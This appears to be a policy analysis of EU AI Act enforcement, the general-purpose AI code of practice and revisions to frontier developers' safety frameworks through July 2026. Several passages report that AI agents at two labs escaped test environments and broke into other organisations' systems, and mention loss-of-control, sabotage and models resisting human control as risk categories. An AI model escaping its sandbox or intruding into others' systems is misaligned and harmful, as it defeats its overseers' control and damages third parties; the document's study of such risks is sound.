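A signatory must write a safety framework that is at least state of the art and covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each danger, the company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and outline the safeguards each tier will need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

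Much of this resembles the frameworks that developers had already published, so the drafters probably learned at least as much from the companies as the companies learned from them. But the code goes further in one respect by including a form of pause commitment, under which a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Each company chooses its own test of what is acceptable, but it has to justify the test to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for errors in its evaluations.

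SB 53 gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks. The code weakens that incentive because a framework without measurable risk tiers would not comply with it. The code would prevent lax tiers only if the AI Office told companies when their idea of acceptable risk was wrong.

Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. By the time they release a model, they must also send a report that explains in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The AI Office can accept a shorter interim report at release and wait up to 15 business days for the rest if it thinks the company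 is acting in good faith.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Companies have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A company whose AI system broke into another company's computers might therefore have to report it within five days even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its break-in of July 2026.

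The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Published frameworks are therefore an incomplete measure of how companies respond to regulation, because a developer could make a strong promise to the AI Office that outsiders never read. California's publication duty has reduced this problem since January 2026, but it doesn't require a company to publish everything it tells the AI Office.

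In return for these promises, a signatory gets easier supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and won't necessarily treat a company as having broken it if the company needs time to carry out all the measures. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Segerson and Miceli describe a similar bargain, except that the Commission can offer only a lighter burden under the law, not the absence of a law. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

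### What changed between the drafts

Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts began drafting the code in September 2024 and that some 1,000 participants could comment. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had better access to the process than others. One of those papers came from Meta, which called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access.

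The code became somewhat narrower between its first draft, in November 2024, and the final text. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final text leaves it out of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and mentions non-discrimination only among the examples that companies should consider when looking for other risks.

The drafters also weakened the duty to publish. In early versions they expected companies to publish their frameworks and model reports with sensitive passages removed, but in the final text they asked for summaries, and only where necessary.

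According to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, civil society groups objected in March 2025 that the third draft had retreated from making third-party evaluation the default. The final text still makes it the default. A company that releases a model without an outside evaluation must show either that the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or that the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

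Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the first two changes, but the evidence shows more clearly that lobbyists had access than that they had influence. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code, according to the newspaper Dawn. The drafters also had a legal reason to drop discrimination from the main list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. It is harder to find a similar legal reason for publishing less.

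### Who signed and who refused

Among the frontier developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including the French developer Mistral AI and many smaller European companies. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as part of its commitment to making its models available to Europeans. Google signed more reluctantly and warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

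Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluation, which the code normally requires but the text of the Act, as CSIS notes, does not. Because it did not sign, Meta could still argue that it can meet its legal duties without outside evaluators.

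Refusing to sign the code doesn't remove those duties, because they come from the Act. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects it to explain how its measures satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. The Commission also warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta may therefore have more freedom than a signatory to choose its methods, but also more paperwork.

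Google signed the code but Meta did not, although both sell to hundreds of millions of Europeans and could face very large fines. This complicates the prediction that companies more exposed to a rule will promise more. Meta had released the weights of its leading models for anyone to download, which makes some of the code's measures harder to carry out. The difficulty of keeping a promise seems to have mattered as well as the size of the threat.

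### Would Brussels enforce it?

Companies asked the Commission to delay the Act before its duties began. In July 2025 the Commission replied that it would not do so at that time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that delayed part of the Act. It said consultations had revealed concerns about how companies and authorities could apply the law in practice.

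The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the rules for general-purpose models in place. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which marks every passage the Omnibus changed, shows no changes to the articles that set the 10^25 presumption and the fines. But until the amendments were final, a developer could reasonably have hoped that its deadline would be postponed too.

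Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026, and since then the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a lawyer at Sidley Austin said a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers. Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

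Pressure from the American government is the strongest reason to doubt that the Commission will use these powers. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a separate law on digital markets, and Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the American government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American commerce. Tariffs would hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with AI, so their governments may press the Commission to be lenient. But the Commission fined Google despite earlier American complaints. The American government had also taken Anthropic's models off the market itself in June, which may make it harder to dismiss European concern about the same models as protectionism.

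The AI Office is also short of people. It competes with rich companies for the same experts, and it supervises more than frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also oversees AI products whose maker built the underlying model, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. People disagree about how it should use its limited staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants it to work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms, while Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned it against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control.

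Even weak enforcement could matter to a large developer, because the possible fines are high. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion sees a 5% chance that the Commission will fine it, and expects any fine to be a third of the maximum. Its expected fine is €10 million, roughly ten times the largest penalty SB 53 allows for one violation. An order to withdraw a model from the European market could cost the company more than the fine.

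### The research exemption and the first cases

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, which gave the Commission its first chance to use its powers. Officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

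Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

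Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion, in the article that sets the law's scope. Legislators did not want to regulate laboratory work that never reaches a customer.

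The Commission has several possible replies. The exemption in the definition covers models only before they go on the market, so it may not protect a company testing a model it already sells. The Act also requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", a requirement that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A company can't always avoid the rules by keeping a model in-house, since the Commission applies them to some internal uses, such as those essential to providing a product or service to others.

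OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the code, which commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They would find it awkward to argue that their tests were outside the AI Office's authority. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act or obstructing its enforcement, not for breaking the code alone.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

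A fine would still take a long time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can also reduce or cancel any fine, so the courts may have to decide how far the research exemption goes. If they read it broadly, a developer could run its most capable unreleased models with few European duties until it was ready to sell them, and the Act would do little about accidents before then.

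## How the developers' safety frameworks changed, 2023 to July 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. All five have since revised their frameworks, Anthropic eight times.

| Developer | Framework | First version | Later versions, to July 2026 |
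|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023, as a beta | 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
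| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025 | 1.1 (14 July 2025), 2 (7 April 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | Final version (20 August 2025) |

A company can add a new danger to its framework and, in the same revision, allow itself to go ahead anyway. So it helps to judge separately how demanding the promises are, how specific they are, how much they depend on what rivals do, and how easily outsiders can check them.

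### Anthropic's policy before 2026

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-3, for example, was for models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and it required better protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company presented this as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

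The pause commitment began with a very narrow exception. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. In version 2.0, in October 2024, the company widened the exception, sixteen months before the commitment disappeared. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

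Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic six months between rounds of testing instead of three. The next revision, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

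In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the company's safety framework extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who set out to steal a model's weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the old standard may have been unrealistic, but eight days after the change the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

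### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports, and puts the company's commitments about competitors in an appendix. It drops the promise to pause. Anthropic argued mainly that a developer that pauses alone falls behind less careful ones.

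Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't keep its remaining commitments. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, the company added that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should. Any company can do that, so the addition didn't commit Anthropic to anything.

Some of the stronger safeguards in Anthropic's old policy are now only recommendations. The old policy would have required more capable models to have security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing their weights, which is Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic now recommends this level to the industry and says it will "strive to advance" its recommendations, but doesn't commit to meeting them on its own.

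If a new Anthropic model crossed a threshold that calls for Level 4 security and no rival had that level of security, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to provide it unless the company first publicly invoked its exception and explained why. Version 3.0 requires it only if other companies adopt it or Anthropic has a clear lead. Otherwise, Anthropic can proceed with weaker security without that explanation.

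Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. A model crosses the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model didn't cross the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. So it dropped the threshold at about the time its models were approaching it. The company still recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the higher threshold.

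Anthropic also changed the list of dangers in its RSP. It added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with wide access to a company's systems manipulates how people train or use later models. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April because of the model's hacking ability, although the RSP did not require it to. A company can be more careful than its framework requires, and comparing published texts won't show this.

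Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These protections include access controls, security measures and classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. This second promise depends on what rivals do, but it could only make Anthropic's safeguards stronger.

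The largest addition is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all of the company's public models, and internal models that could pose significant extra risk. In each report, the company must explain why it decided to proceed and assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what rivals' models already pose. If five rival models already gave novices the same help with a weapon, a sixth would add little marginal risk even if the overall risk was high. When a decision depends partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

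Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says missing these goals would reflect poorly on it, but they are not "hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, both easier to achieve than Level 4 security. It had started a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

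### A separate document for the law

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, compares this framework with Anthropic's RSP. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and sabotage and loss of control. It defines an incident as large-scale if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In the RSP, Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for much worse events, such as threats to human existence.

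Anthropic therefore dropped cyberattacks and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy, the RSP, but kept them in the document it wrote for regulators. Because the two are separate, it can rewrite the RSP without changing the document it relies on for compliance. Most of what remains in the RSP is there by choice, so version 3.0 is better evidence about voluntary promises than a revision that mixes voluntary and legally required commitments.

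### Arguments about version 3.0

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry was the loss of the pause commitment. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have meant publicly breaking a promise, which would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while an actual pause would have signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report that finds the risk too high but justifies the release anyway won't have the same effect. They also expected other companies to cite Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own, without adding reports or roadmaps as Anthropic had.

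They thought Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, for example by promising a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. They also argued that if the company really believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, because an outside reviewer has to examine a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report.

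In favour, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic was never likely to pause. If it had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an open admission to either outcome. They also valued the risk reports, because no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way or covers internal models like this. They valued the roadmap because the old policy had never clearly defined its higher safety levels or said how the company would reach them.

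This case is more persuasive about the policy's honesty than about its strength. A promise that a company would probably break can still make it hesitate, because breaking it is embarrassing, and version 3.0 removed that deterrent. But outsiders can now check more of the company's reasoning. Whether the policy became weaker overall depends on how much one valued the pause commitment, and people already disagreed about that before 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but he conceded that readers could easily get the impression it was binding itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, since the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

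The later updates mostly added oversight. In version 3.2, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the structure of version 3.0, including the industry-wide recommendations and the appendix on competitors.

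### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical for several dangers. OpenAI promised to release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place. In April 2025 it replaced this scale with two thresholds, High and Critical, and a judgment of whether a model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

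The second version has more procedure than the first. Staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, or OpenAI expects it to, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company never releases the model. Halting development is one of the measures OpenAI lists for that level. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the advisory group, but a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision.

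OpenAI shortened its list of dangers. It now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, and treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the beta version of OpenAI's framework had also included a dedicated effort to find dangers nobody had thought of yet. It found that by 2025 none of the twelve published frameworks it examined had a proper process for this.

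OpenAI's voluntary framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law is much lower, at 50 deaths or serious injuries. An accident that killed 500 people would exceed the law's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's RSP also sets a higher threshold than the law.

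In the same revision, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. It must first judge that the change doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception. Even if every developer followed them, each could still lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful company, which could then lower its own further.

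At Google DeepMind the most revealing changes came in version 3.0, in September 2025. The company added harmful manipulation as a danger, extended its treatment of models that resist human control, and applied some of its rules to models it uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues compared the text with version 2.0 and found that several promises had become less specific:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
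|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI-driven research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough) | Google DeepMind "will" update them | It "may" update them if it considers this necessary |
| Oversight | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
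| Rivals | No provision | Google DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models |

An outsider could at least try to measure whether AI research was moving at twice its earlier speed, but would find it much harder to show that Google DeepMind had ignored a "substantial" acceleration over an unspecified period. The company didn't explain the new wording in a change log, so Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had learned that the old thresholds were poorly chosen or wanted more freedom. They add that a company can simplify its public text while making its internal practice stricter.

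Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, has a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches a severe-harm threshold. It also recommends a RAND security level for each severe-harm threshold. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends Level 4, which Anthropic had also just moved to its recommendations.

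### Meta and xAI

Meta's framework got longer and, in places, stricter. In April 2026 Meta added loss of control to the risks the framework covered, which already included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The test for loss of control has two steps. Meta first checks whether a model has the minimum capabilities a dangerous scenario would require and, if it does, tests it on complex, realistic tasks. Meta published a similar sequence of simple and difficult challenges for cyberattacks. It published no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, although these are among the dangers experts discuss most.

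Meta also stated that its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model or ask for more testing. The board has general oversight, but the framework doesn't specify whether the board can stop a release. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Meta had retreated from its earlier pause commitment for models at the "critical" threshold.

Meta's framework refers to rivals less obviously than the others do. One way a model can reach the critical threshold is to "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. A rival's carelessness can therefore reduce Meta's obligations without Meta invoking any exception.

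xAI weakened its promises most plainly. In its draft of February 2025, the company committed to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations. In the final version it "may" notify law enforcement, and "may" give qualified outside testers fuller versions of what it publishes, but the commitment to external testing is gone. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. In July 2025, between the two versions, the company had released Grok 4, whose scores on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Since that text was only a draft, xAI hadn't formally broken a promise, but it did remove a limit that its own product had just passed.

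In the final version of its safety framework, xAI set quantitative limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which most of its competitors did not. But it also reserved the right to release a model whose expected benefits outweigh the risks identified by a particular test, and it did not say who would make that judgement.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this, because OpenAI added its provision on rivals in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added its own in September 2025, well before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework but after Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024.

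### Scores and grades

Two organisations have tried to measure how strong the frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

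The Future of Life Institute gives letter grades instead. For its July 2026 edition, it gathered public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June and sent them to seven outside experts. Its grade for safety frameworks covers what companies promise, while a separate grade for risk assessment covers the tests they ran on their leading models.

| Developer | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment grade (Future of Life Institute) |
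|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

The percentages are low partly because the standard is high. The median for all twelve companies was 18%, and a company that copied the best provision from every framework would score only 54%. The gap between the two scores was widest for governance, where the industry could borrow existing practices such as risk committees and internal audits but mostly hadn't. Seven of the twelve frameworks didn't mention internal audit.

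G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, ahead of three of the five frontier developers in the table. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so the score should be treated with some caution. They also suggest that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because it is less likely to have to act on them.

The method rewards companies for covering a subject, whether or not they cover it well. A company could define a clear threshold, set it far too high and still get most of the points. The scores are also subjective, though Stelling and colleagues had several researchers review them and published their reasons, which makes the scores easier to dispute. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so the 34% dates from before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

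The institute's experts did grade Anthropic's framework after the company dropped its pause commitment, using version 3.2, and still gave it the highest grade. The grade combines four broad subjects, much like SaferAI's, and the pause commitment is a small part of one of them. Anthropic did well for its detailed thresholds, its responsible officer and its outside reviews. A company can therefore keep a respectable grade after removing the promise that would have constrained it most.

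Grades at the bottom are also hard to interpret because they reflect more than the frameworks themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, have no published framework but received a D- because they had signed general safety commitments and have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step higher.

The Future of Life Institute has published its index four times, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C, while Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F. The July 2026 report lists OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place and C in another, so it either stayed at C+ or fell to C. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

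These grade changes are weak evidence of whether frameworks got stronger. The overall grade averages six subjects, and in July 2026 the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to a subject other than frameworks. A new expert also joined the panel. Not every expert grades every subject, and each decides how to weight the indicators, so changing one grader could move a company's grade by a step. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, which left the experts with less information. Comparing the texts of successive framework versions is more reliable than comparing grades.

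### Did the companies keep their promises?

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks just before that deadline, which suggests the pledge helped produce them. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve signatories had published a framework by the time of their study and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Two-thirds is a fairly good rate for a promise nobody could enforce, although publishing a document is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to fulfil.

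The Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The weaker pause commitments of 2025 and 2026 are difficult to reconcile with that promise. A company could argue in its defence that the Seoul text let it choose its own thresholds and consider many factors, so it may tolerate a risk that its rivals already impose on everyone. The promise would then have little force, because it would constrain a company least when the whole industry was behaving recklessly.

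Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the White House commitments of 2023, and found it for an average of 53% of what the companies had promised. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten 41%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Large frontier developers therefore scored higher than the rest, but they also publish more of the evidence the study relied on.

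Some of the high scores mean less than they appear to. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Scores differed more on the more demanding promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested their models for all the dangers the White House listed, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Two researchers scored each promise independently and agreed in about three quarters of cases before discussing the rest, which is reasonable given how vaguely the White House had worded some of the promises.

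Wang and colleagues cannot show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour, because a company that already tested its models would have scored well without doing anything new. They also stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, a few weeks before Trump repealed Biden's executive order. The commitments remained in place after the repeal, but the study cannot show whether companies kept following them once the threat of federal rules had fallen.

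The evidence on the frameworks themselves consists mostly of single cases. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced some tests of autonomy without first changing the policy that specified them. Some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had endangered anyone, and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. In several cases it resolved the problem by changing or clarifying the rule, including the missed deadline.

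Anthropic could report a three-day delay only because it had promised a specific interval. A company that promises to test its models "regularly" has no deadline to miss. Counting admitted failures would therefore penalise the developer with the clearest promises, and other developers may have few known violations only because their promises were too vague to break.

Anthropic has kept at least one later promise that outsiders could check. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report them.

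OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had used its model widely before outsiders finished testing it. This doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's framework. The institute's experts found that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials on its leading model to measure how much it helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

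Outside reviews would make most of these questions easier to settle. Anthropic commissions one about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined contains a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

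## Threat, competition, capability and copying as explanations

The table compares the threat from each government with changes in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Period | US federal threat | State threat | EU threat | Frameworks | Did they move together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2023 | Rising | Low | Rising | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first | Yes |
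| Jan–Sep 2024 | Roughly steady | Rising, with SB 1047 | Rising | Google DeepMind publishes its first; Seoul promises | Yes |
| Oct 2024–Apr 2025 | Falling | Lower after the veto | Rising | Anthropic and OpenAI loosen theirs; Meta and xAI publish their first | Partly |
| May–Dec 2025 | Low | Rising | Duties begin | More dangers covered, vaguer promises | Partly |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Low | SB 53 in force | Fines approaching | Anthropic drops its pause commitment but adds risk reports | No |
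| Apr–Jul 2026 | Rising | SB 53 in force | Fines approaching | Meta and Google DeepMind mostly add promises; xAI mostly cuts them | Mostly |

The match in 2023 and 2024 is weaker evidence than it appears, because none of the five companies revised a framework before October 2024. Until then, the only change a company could make was to publish its first one. Still, Anthropic made a demanding promise to pause when no law or disaster had prompted it, which counts against the prediction that promises stay weak until a disaster happens.

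The clearest mismatch between the threat of regulation and a company's commitments came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The federal threat was low, but SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks and the EU would be able to impose fines within six months. If companies respond to the total threat, the timing is surprising.

A defender of the threat view can reply that neither law required this promise, since both let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring a pause commitment. Governor Hochul gave up the strict version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its commitment.

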